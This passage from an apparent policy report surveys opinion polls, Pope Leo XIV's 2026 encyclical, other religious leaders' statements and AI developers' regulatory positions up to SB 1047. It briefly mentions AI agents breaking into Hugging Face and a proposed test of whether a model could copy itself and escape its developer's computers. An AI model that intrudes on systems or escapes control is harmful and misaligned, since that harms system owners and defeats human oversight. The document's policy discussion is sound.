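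Evidence on whether ideology shapes Europeans' views of AI is mixed. In the German survey of 2023, 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters wanted legal requirements for AI, a smaller gap than on most political issues. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology didn't affect which regulatory designs people preferred. But Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), analysing British Social Attitudes data, report that political orientation shapes how people see AI. They measured whether people were libertarian or authoritarian as well as left-wing or right-wing. Lundgren and Tallberg's measure covered only economic questions such as income equality and public ownership, so it could have missed divisions over surveillance or personal freedom.

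### Comparing European and American figures

Eurobarometer and Gallup both found 80% support for AI rules, but the match is largely a coincidence because their questions differed. Eurobarometer found 80% in favour of careful regulation, in response to a question about regulating AI development that mentioned constraints on developers. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

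Small differences in wording can produce large gaps in poll results, even between neighbouring countries. Some 70% of Germans feared that AI would become uncontrollable, while 34% of Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. This doesn't necessarily mean that Germans are twice as worried, because people can fear something without expecting it, and the Swedish question described a much more specific event.

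Translation may also have affected the answers. Dynata had professional translators prepare the seven-country questionnaire, but German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. If that word appeared in the German version, some respondents may have been thinking of crime or military threats. People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than respondents in any other country did. They also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, at 5.59 out of 7, yet they barely preferred safety to innovation. To them, "regulation" may mean the state promoting AI as much as restraining it.

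The most reliable comparison between Americans and Europeans is the experiment that gave both the same pairs of proposals in the same month, because making people choose between proposals avoids the problem with rating scales, though not the problem with translation. Americans preferred safety to innovation by a wide margin, but a smaller one than Germans or Britons. Of the three groups, only Americans had no preference for international rules.

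## The Catholic Church and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

The Catholic Church has wanted binding international rules on AI since December 2023, when Pope Francis called for a treaty. His successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Both popes argue mainly from human dignity rather than from a forecast of disaster, so their position is a good test of whether the case for preventive regulation depends on the danger being near.

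### What authority an encyclical has

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches on a moral or social question. Popes used to write encyclicals for bishops, but now also address them to ordinary Catholics and the broader public (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2026). Encyclicals are authoritative but not normally infallible. Pius XII wrote in *Humani Generis* (1950) that Catholics owe assent to what encyclicals teach, even though popes don't use their supreme authority in them.

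That authority is greater for moral principles than for policies. *Donum Veritatis*, a 1990 Vatican instruction, accepts that Church documents on practical matters can contain "contingent and conjectural elements" and have deficiencies. A Catholic who denied that all people have equal dignity would be rejecting Church teaching. But a Catholic could accept that principle and fairly disagree about means, for example by thinking that lawsuits protect people from AI better than a regulator would.

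Unlike most moral authorities, the Church can also act on its own advice by negotiating and ratifying treaties. In 2017 its central government, the Holy See, was one of the first three parties to ratify the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons.

It is much less certain that encyclicals change public opinion. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) compared US surveys from before and after Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Americans who had heard of the encyclical were more politically divided over climate change than those who hadn't, and conservatives who had heard of it tended to think the pope less credible on the subject. By 2026, AI had not divided American voters as deeply as climate change had, so an encyclical on AI might meet less resistance.

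### From a pledge to a treaty

The Church's first major statement on AI was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary pledge with no penalties for companies that broke it. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, signed it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian innovation ministry. The signatories promised to follow six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also encouraged new regulation for technologies with a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

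Francis went much further in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He urged countries to adopt a "binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI, and wrote that regulation should prevent harmful practices as well as encourage good ones. He made this request two and a half years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

In June 2024 Pope Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies. He asked its leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons, saying that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He also discussed software that advises judges on whether a prisoner can safely move to home confinement. He said the software bases its predictions on categories of past data, but people keep developing and can surprise us. This objection would apply even if the predictions were usually right, because it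 concerns who should decide a person's future.

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture published a longer note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, in January 2025. It ranks below an encyclical but addresses catastrophe directly. After discussing autonomous weapons, it describes the fear among some AI researchers that the technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and concludes that the danger "demands serious attention". It gives no date or probability. The note also calls for legal frameworks that keep companies and other organisations accountable for what their AI does.

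### What Leo asks for

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). *Rerum Novarum* addressed the treatment of industrial workers about a century after factories began to spread in Europe. Leo XIV published his encyclical three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. By Collingridge's reasoning, he knows less about the harms of AI than Leo XIII knew about the harms of factories, but he has a better chance of influencing how the technology develops.

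The encyclical has five chapters and about 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). Leo opens it with a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and building a city. The first two chapters cover the history and principles of Catholic social teaching. The other three apply those principles to technology and power, to truth, work and freedom, and to war and peace.

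The table shows where he places the main harms. The last column is a judgement about the harms and doesn't come from the encyclical.

| Harm | Where Leo places it | Would it need AI more capable than today's? |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Chapter three, on the "technocratic paradigm" and digital power | No |
| Damage to truth and democracy | Chapter four, on truth as a common good | No |
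| Unemployment and loss of dignity at work | Chapter four, on work | No, though more capable AI could make it far worse |
| Dependence, social control and new forms of slavery | Chapter four, on freedom | No |
| AI in weapons | Chapter five, on the culture of power | No |
| Lasting loss of human control over AI | No heading of its own | Probably |

Leo seems to have heard about loss of control mainly in connection with weapons, which is also how *Antiqua et nova* discussed it. When he presented the encyclical on 25 May, he described two dangers that don't require superintelligence. He said he had heard "very troubling voices" about increasingly autonomous weapons that are practically beyond effective human control. OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that he also described algorithms that can deny people healthcare, employment or security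 because of prejudiced data.

The encyclical makes requests of companies, governments and international bodies. Leo called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). He also called on world leaders to agree on global rules for the industry, according to The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026). A good part of the last chapter is about the crisis of multilateralism and the need for diplomacy.

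Leo wants both law and moral restraint. He was more specific about the law on 30 October 2026, when he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice. He said these institutions are missing, although the principles are already known. He asked for shared standards and independent oversight, so that people can examine decisions about developing and using AI, challenge them when necessary and obtain remedies for harm.

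Independent oversight of development, which aims to prevent harm, and remedies for harm that has already happened together go well beyond the Rome Call, in which companies judged their own conduct. But Leo's description could fit either a regulator that can block a dangerous model or a weaker body that can only question a company's decision, and that difference is one of the most important for frontier models.

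In the same speech he insisted that machines are tools, not persons, and should have no legal status. This matters in practice because, if the law treated an AI agent as a person, its developer might try to blame the agent for a break-in.

### From human dignity to public authority

The encyclical's second chapter lists the principles Leo relies on, including human dignity, the common good, subsidiarity and solidarity. Together with earlier Church documents, these principles support roughly the following argument for regulation.

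1. Every person has equal dignity, regardless of ability, wealth or usefulness. The religious reason is that God created all people in God's image.
2. People can flourish only under certain shared conditions, such as peace, honest information and access to work. Catholic teaching calls the sum of these conditions the common good.
3. AI developers' decisions affect those conditions for everyone, including people who never use AI.
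4. Companies that compete for profit won't reliably protect the common good without outside pressure.
5. Governments exist to serve the common good. Leo XIII wrote in *Rerum Novarum* that if people suffer or face harm that nothing else can prevent, "the public authority must step in to deal with it".
6. AI crosses borders, so governments need international institutions as well as national laws.

The argument can work without its religious premise. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 affirms equal dignity without mentioning God, and someone who accepts equal dignity on secular grounds can follow the remaining steps. The disagreement is mostly about facts. People differ over whether companies would protect the public without being forced to, and whether international bodies would work. If lawsuits and the fear of a ruined reputation were enough to keep developers careful, Leo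 XIII's condition that nothing else can prevent the harm would not be met, and the case for new rules would be much weaker.

Subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body shouldn't take over what a smaller one can do well, limits how far the argument goes. A school can decide how its pupils use chatbots, but it can't stop a foreign company from releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen. John XXIII argued in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), written soon after the Cuban missile crisis, that worldwide problems require a public authority with worldwide reach. Subsidiarity would count against giving such an authority power over uses of AI that one country can manage alone.

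An argument from dignity also leads to different rules from an argument that only weighs harms and benefits. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly refuses treatment to ten patients a year but saves enough money to treat a hundred others. If only the number of patients treated matters, the hospital should keep it. Someone who starts from dignity could accept the software too, but would insist that each of the ten can find out why they were refused and appeal to a person. The two approaches conflict most over weapons. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, more civilians would die under a ban. Francis's position implies that the ban would still be right, because a machine can't bear moral responsibility for a killing. Many people who accept equal dignity will find that hard to agree with.

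### If catastrophe is distant or never comes

None of the argument's six steps includes a date or a probability of disaster. Existing harms are enough to start it, so it would still support rules on biased algorithms, manipulation and autonomous weapons if the worst dangers were decades away or never came. It therefore differs from the case for acting early that rests mainly on irreversible catastrophe.

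Forecasts do matter for how strict the rules should be. Leo XIII added that the law should go no further than is needed to remedy the harm. Even a small risk could justify requiring developers to publish safety plans, but a long pause could damage the common good if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Compulsory tests of whether models can help with biological weapons fall in between, since they make sense only if such help is plausible.

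Catholic teaching also addresses uncertain dangers. Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'*, about the environment, that if the available information suggests serious and irreversible damage, a project should stop or change even without conclusive proof, and its supporters should have to show that it is safe. The same reasoning applied to frontier models would support compulsory testing before release, and perhaps a pause. This reasoning requires some evidence that the damage is possible, but not that it is imminent.

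Although a nearer catastrophe would strengthen the case for regulation in general, it would weaken the case for relying on an international institution, the measure Leo considers most urgent, because such institutions take a long time to build. Governments set up a working group on a chemical weapons ban in 1980, and the resulting convention, with an inspectorate to enforce it, took effect in 1997. If an AI catastrophe were twenty years away, starting on an institution now would leave about enough time. If it were two years away, an institution that took seventeen years would come too late, and governments would need something quicker, such as national laws or an agreement among the few countries that have frontier developers.

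### Reception and objections

Archbishop Paul Coakley, president of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), was among the first Catholic leaders to welcome the encyclical. In the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development, called AI's pace unparalleled and said it affected "the very nature of human coexistence". He thought Christianity's most original contribution was the conviction that people are always more than their achievements and data profiles.

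Crux's *In the AI revolution, Leo XIV wants a third way between Terminator and Wall-E* (2026) describes the pope as seeking an alternative to the futures shown in two films. In *The Terminator*, machines try to exterminate humanity, and in *Wall-E*, they leave people comfortable and helpless. The comparison suits the encyclical, which treats both weapons and dependence on technology as dangers.

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the launch, and in the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) the pope thanked him and accepted his "invitation to walk together". This carries a risk, because a company that appears beside a pope gains moral prestige, which could help it shape rules in its own favour. However, Leo asked developers to put the common good before profit, which no company has a commercial reason to request. The Vatican also listens to people outside the industry,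 and the Pontifical Academy for Life held the October meeting jointly with the Future of Life Institute. Neither fact rules out undue influence, and the main test will be whether the Church supports rules that its industry partners oppose.

A more basic complaint is that Leo's requests are too vague. Robust regulation could mean the EU's AI Act or a licensing system, so politicians who disagree could both quote him. Even a binding treaty can require little. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies and excludes national defence, so it would do nothing about the weapons that worry both popes most. The traditional reply comes from John Paul II, who wrote in *Centesimus Annus* (1991) that the Church "has no models to present", because workable ones depend on circumstances. That is a good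 reason for a pope not to specify a computing threshold like the one in California's SB 53, which could soon be out of date. But whether a regulator should be able to block a release is a question about who holds power and needs little technical detail, so John Paul's argument is a weaker reason for leaving it open.

Defenders of free markets could object that profit funds research into new medicines, and that companies usually earn it by making something people want. John Paul II largely agreed, and in the same encyclical he accepted the market economy and a legitimate role for profit, provided that a strong legal framework directs economic freedom towards the good of the whole person. Rules that apply to every company can also help a careful one, because competitors can't undercut it by skipping safety tests. It is less clear whether the rules help smaller firms, since a large developer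 can afford more lawyers and auditors.

The oldest objection is that popes should leave such matters to others. In 2015 Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for US president, said that he didn't get his economic policy from the pope. Francis had written in *Laudato Si'* that the Church doesn't presume to settle scientific questions or replace politics. That answer is convincing for the harms in *Magnifica Humanitas* that are mainly moral, such as an algorithm treating a sick person unjustly. It is less convincing for loss of control, whose likelihood is disputed. A pope can tell people to take the experts' warnings seriously, but his agreement doesn't make those warnings more likely to be true.

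### Statements since July 2026

The Holy See was stressing international cooperation on AI by 10 July, before the attack on Hugging Face became public (The Catholic Herald, *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*). News of the attack had no obvious effect on Leo's next major speech on AI, given to a network of Catholic legislators on 21 August, which focused on who controls AI rather than on humans losing control of it. He called AI "one of the defining questions of our age" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). He also warned that algorithms were creating a new form of domination, that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism", and that it threatened the family (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*).

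Discussion turned to slowing AI development in September, after the leaders of several AI companies appealed for it. Two Catholic AI experts thought the appeals worth heeding, according to Christian (2026), in *Experts*. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, pointed out that Leo had talked about a pause long before. However, talking about a pause is very different from asking governments to impose one, and in October Leo gave priority to institutions.

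Leo spoke most directly about catastrophe on 28 September, at a press conference on his flight home from France. President Trump had dismissed fears of AI going rogue. Leo answered that they were not "fake news" and that people should discuss and act on AI experts' safety concerns (Associated Press, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, 2026). He also said that he could still "sleep at night" (OSV News, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026) and added that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, 2026). Four days earlier, a News International headline about him had used the word "apocalypse", which makes him sound far more alarmed than he did on the plane.

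Leo's remarks on the plane are the clearest sign that events changed what he talked about, but only weak evidence that they changed his policy. He was speaking to journalists during a public argument about slowing down AI, and the Church had already been asking for binding rules for almost three years. American opinion changed similarly over the same months, as the importance people gave to AI grew much faster than their support for regulating it.

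On 2 December Leo met participants in a summit of Nobel Peace laureates on AI, nuclear weapons and climate change. He encouraged them to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace", according to the Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument of peace'*.

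## Protestant, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim and interfaith statements

Some religious leaders outside the Catholic Church want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, some want a ban on autonomous weapons, and many ask only that people develop AI with moral care. These leaders have less authority over their followers than a pope does. Southern Baptists pass resolutions that no church has to follow, the Orthodox churches govern themselves, and neither Judaism nor Islam has a single leader. A signature on a statement therefore often shows one prominent person's view rather than the teaching of a whole religion.

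### From an advisory council to a prohibition

On 21 May 2025 the American evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, both allies of President Trump, published an open letter to him. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* notes that Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign and that Rodriguez had spoken at his 2017 inauguration. The letter appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). In it, they suggested that an advisory council or an existing agency consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted progress to accelerate "responsibly" and insisted that the United States must win the AI race. The only thing they opposed building was "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

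An advisory council couldn't stop a company from building uncontrollable machines. A country that must win a race also has a strong reason to build the most capable system before its rivals do, whether or not it can control the result. Moore and Rodriguez avoided this conflict by separating uncontrollable machines from tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems. Their position is consistent only if a country can win with the tools alone, and they gave no evidence that it can.

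Five months later Moore supported a much stronger statement, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025. It had almost 65,000 signatures by the time of a later newsletter from the institute. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Moore among the signatories, along with Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This is in effect a pause on one kind of AI, since the prohibition would end once both conditions were met.

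When Moore signed, he repeated the May letter's line about uncontrollable machines almost word for word. His view of the danger seems to have stayed the same, while his request changed from advice to a binding stop. The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the change, because it happened nine months later.

Under the condition about public buy-in, the prohibition would remain even if scientists proved that superintelligence was safe, as long as most people still didn't want it. That suits someone who believes that people shouldn't hand over their work and judgment to machines, however reliable. A critic could answer that a majority shouldn't be able to block a safe technology that might cure a minority's diseases. Legislators would have to decide who would measure scientific consensus, who would enforce the prohibition, and how it would apply to other countries, because the statement doesn't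 specify any of this.

In the same month, Jewish and Christian leaders in Rome signed a joint statement that drew a "collective moral red line" against building superintelligence before people agree that it is safe and controllable and that the public wants it, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Kim and Moore signed this one too, as did Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and Rabbi David Bashevkin of 18Forty. The two October statements shared signatories and used nearly the same conditions, so they are not independent evidence of how many religious leaders want a prohibition.

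The Rome signatories also wanted independent evaluation of AI systems, which could mean testing models for dangerous capabilities or testing how fairly they treat religions. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) describes an evaluation tool discussed at the summit and quotes a speaker who said the sponsors wanted AI models to be "faith-neutral". A test of religious fairness would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

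The Future of Life Institute has had a large part in organising religious opinion. It hosted the letter and released the Statement on Superintelligence. It also supports a programme that equips pastors and imams to discuss AI's risks with their communities, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). The leaders may be entirely sincere, but fewer groups arrived at the idea separately than there are statements.

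### Churches that ask for regulation

In June 2023, delegates from member churches of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* at their annual meeting. They called on civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use AI "with the utmost care and discernment". A licensing system would satisfy that request, but so might a much weaker law. The delegates also resolved to shape AI proactively instead of responding after it had affected their churches and communities. This resembles the case for preventive regulation, except that it called for early action by Southern Baptists rather than regulators.

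The Southern Baptist Convention's resolution on AI is vague, but Alford (2023) reports in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence* that it would guide the denomination's government lobbyists as well as church leaders. AI regulation was not a priority at the Convention's June 2026 meeting, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eleven texts in its *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) was about AI. One was about digital technology, and it explained why online worship can't replace gathering in person.

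The World Council of Churches has 356 Protestant, Orthodox, Anglican and other member churches, representing more than 580 million Christians. In June 2023 its governing committee asked those churches to press their governments for "swift action to establish appropriate regulatory regimes and accountability frameworks" (*WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*, 2023). The committee called for binding rules more clearly than the Southern Baptists did that month, but it didn't specify what the rules should require.

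The World Council of Churches has been far more specific about war. In June 2026 it joined other organisations in urging states and companies to halt the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026) adds that the council has long wanted a ban on autonomous weapons before armies come to rely on them. Alongside this preventive measure, the joint statement includes a reactive one, criminal responsibility for people who deploy AI systems used to commit international crimes. Its signatories argue that the software is unreliable and that it changes how armies fight, so more accurate software would answer only part of their objection.

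Some Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords, where the Archbishop of Canterbury, Sarah Mullally, led a debate on 5 June 2026. She cited evidence that chatbots let users role-play incest, child sexual abuse and rape, and called existing regulation "wholly inadequate" to prevent such harms. She also said that people must develop AI "at a human pace, with human objectives" (Archbishop of Canterbury, 2026). This sounds like support for pacing AI development, but she didn't propose a bill, a treaty or a limit on capabilities.

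Another bishop, the Bishop of Worcester, had supported Lord Holmes's bill, which would have created a national AI authority. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* records that the bishop called the proposal "timely and thoughtful" but also said that innovation needed enthusiastic encouragement. The church's General Synod, its legislature, has focused more on employment. Church of England (2024) reports that in February 2024 the Synod overwhelmingly approved a motion on the dignity and value of work in an age of AI.

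### Agreement on principles

The Rome Call, a voluntary pledge that the Vatican launched in 2020, has the broadest interfaith agreement. Muslim and Jewish leaders signed it in January 2023, with Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Peace Forum and Chief Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, taking part, according to FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023). More leaders signed in July 2024 in Hiroshima, at a meeting with representatives of 11 world religions, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024).

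These signatures show that people from very different traditions accept principles such as transparency and responsibility. They are weak evidence of support for preventive regulation, because the pledge is not binding. A more precise pledge would probably have drawn a narrower range of signatories. People from eleven religions can easily agree that AI should serve humanity, but they would find it harder to agree on which models a state may block.

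Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew, the spiritual leader of the world's Orthodox Christians, has used some of the most alarming language about AI of any religious leader but has asked governments for very little. In May 2025 he warned of an "impending robotocracy" and offered religious faith as the safeguard, according to *Orthodox Church leader says faith is humanity's safeguard against the 'impending robotocracy'* (Gatopoulos and Giannakouris, 2025). He does think AI needs law, but in a remark quoted in the Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate's *Technology and AI*, he did not press for a particular rule and said he was confident that the relevant institutions would cooperate to ensure an "ethical and legal framework".

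### Benefits, and reasons not to slow down

Most of these leaders also praise AI. Mullally said it was beginning to make childbirth safer, for example by helping to predict pre-eclampsia. Bartholomew sees great potential in environmental protection, education and healthcare, according to Orthodox Times' *Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew on AI* (2026). Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, who chairs the World Council of Churches' governing committee, said in June 2026 that people should neither simply condemn AI nor embrace it enthusiastically, but he thought rules had fallen behind the technology (World Council of Churches, *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence*, 2026).

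The letter to Trump goes furthest in opposing a slowdown. Its signatories pointed out that Christians founded the first hospitals and universities in many countries, and they presented support for science as part of their faith. Someone who believes in a duty to heal the sick has a religious reason to ask how many treatments a rule would delay. A prohibition limited to superintelligence would partly address this concern, because companies could keep building narrower medical tools, but patients would still miss out on any cures that only superintelligence could find.

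Belief about the end of the world could also weaken the case for preventing catastrophe, though it is a poor reason to oppose safety rules. The Southern Baptists affirmed in 2023 that God will bring the world to its end "In His own time and in His own way", and a believer might conclude that AI can't cause human extinction. But a disaster that killed millions of people would be compatible with that belief.

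### Harms and timing

Religious leaders rarely say when they expect a catastrophe. The table lists the harms they named and how they described the timing.

| Statement | Main harms | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Baptist resolution, June 2023 | Loss of dignity, deception, unjust gain and concentrated power | Act before AI affects churches and communities |
| World Council of Churches statement, June 2023 | "Vast" potential for harm, without a ranking | Governments should act swiftly |
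| Evangelical letter to Trump, May 2025 | Mass unemployment, misuse, machines that nobody can control | Artificial general intelligence is approaching |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Lost jobs and freedoms, loss of control, possible extinction (all from the press release) | Less than ten years away, according to experts cited in the press release |
| Jewish-Christian statement in Rome, October 2025 | Unreliable and biased systems, loss of human judgment | Companies are already racing towards superintelligence |
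| Archbishop of Canterbury's speech, June 2026 | Sexual abuse, youth unemployment, damage to truth and trust | Some harms are already happening |

The only number of years appears in the Future of Life Institute's press release, not in the sentence people signed, so a leader could have signed while expecting superintelligence in fifty years. Several leaders do stress how fast AI is advancing. Kim said after the Rome summit that AI's advance was "outstripping our ethical considerations", according to the National Association of Evangelicals. That speed would be a reason to write rules soon even if the worst dangers were far away.

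Loss of control received more attention after the July 2026 attack. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, published in mid-September, reported that Christians were beginning to weigh in on whether AI could end humanity. It mentioned the attack and an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The evangelical writer Russell Moore, who once led the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, argued that month that AI executives' warnings might be true, even if the executives seem unlikeable (Moore 2026, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*). These are the views of journalists and a commentator, not evidence that any denomination changed its official position because of the attack.

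### Whether believers agree

Pollsters usually break down support for AI rules by party, not by religion, so the evidence on believers is mostly indirect. National results do set a minimum. If a share *s* of all adults supports a policy and a share *r* belongs to a religious group, the lowest possible support within that group is

$$\frac{s+r-1}{r}$$

or zero if that is negative. About 62% of American adults are Christian, according to the Pew Research Center's large religion survey of 2023–24. In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, 79% of adults wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use. If Christians made up 62% of that sample, at least 66% of them must have agreed, even if every non-Christian did.

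The minimum is less informative about superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% wanted developers to hold back superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe. That means at least 42% of Christians agreed, and the true share is probably much closer to 64%, because 42% would require every non-Christian to agree. Evangelical Protestants are only about 23% of adults, so their minimum support is 9% for government testing and zero for holding back superintelligence. National polls therefore can't show whether evangelicals agree with Kim and Johnnie Moore.

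GovAI's January 2019 study of American attitudes toward AI used religious affiliation as one predictor of people's views. It is mainly of historical interest because it surveyed people before ChatGPT existed. A new study would need to separate the effect of religion from the effects of party and age. For instance, evangelicals are disproportionately Republican, so any difference between their views and those of other Americans might come from politics rather than faith.

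The Southern Baptist vote is more direct evidence, but about a narrower group. The messengers overwhelmingly approved the 2023 resolution, according to The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023). In the article, a former head of the ethics commission calls such resolutions a serious indicator of Southern Baptist consensus. However, messengers are unusually committed members, and the text was vague enough for people with quite different views on regulation to support.

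No published study seems to show that religious leaders' statements on AI change what believers think. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups of churchgoers the same argument for compulsory AI testing, attributed to their denomination's leader, an AI executive or nobody. Conservative Catholics didn't simply accept *Laudato Si'*, which suggests that the effect could depend on politics.

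Believers can also influence their leaders. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) describes a sermon on AI by Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a 150-or-so-member Baptist church in South Carolina. Hutchinson preached it because his congregation kept asking about AI, and he said their anxiety about it was greater than any he had heard in roughly 50 years of preaching. He based the sermon on the Book of Revelation. People who see AI as a sign of the end times may be very worried about it without thinking that a law could help.

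## AI developers from 2023 to mid-2026: licensing, disclosure and compulsory testing

The companies that build frontier models have asked governments for rules since 2023, but the rules they want have changed. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first proposed licences. In 2024 a California bill much weaker than licensing divided the industry, and the laws that developers supported over the next two years mostly required disclosure. By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test the most capable models before release, but they still disagreed about whether anyone but the developer should be able to block a release.

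### Licences for models that didn't exist yet

According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's computers, and he wanted independent experts to audit compliance.

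Altman said that licensing was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he said might take a long time, and "not for what these models are capable of today". So he was asking for one of the strictest measures available against a danger whose timing he couldn't predict. The request committed OpenAI to little at the time, because Congress had no such bill ready and, by his account, OpenAI's existing products didn't need licences. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was more tentative, suggesting that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements". Under registration, the state would know that a model exists but couldn't refuse it.

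IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency. She wanted rules for risky uses of AI, such as its use in elections, and argued that existing regulators could apply them without the delay of setting up a new body. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Like Altman's, her argument was about timing, but it led to the opposite conclusion, since an agency designed for future dangers might delay action on present ones.

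Two weeks later, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, only Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, did not sign, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The statement gave no date and proposed no policy, so a company head could sign it and still oppose every AI bill that followed. It is therefore better evidence of the signatories' fears than of the regulation they would accept.

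### The dispute over SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and it covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to McKay, in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Developers could also have been liable for catastrophes they should have foreseen, and the quality of their protocol would have counted for or against them.

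The bill was much weaker than what Altman had proposed. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. OpenAI (2024) still opposed it. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that AI needed a federal framework. Wiener answered that OpenAI hadn't criticised any of its provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

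OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to passing anything, so in practice the choice was between a state law and no law.

Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with objections, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California a bad place to develop AI, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements "premature". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and many advocates of open models shared its concerns. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can't shut down those copies or stop people from removing the safeguards, so companies might stop publishing weights for fear of liability. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported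 the bill.

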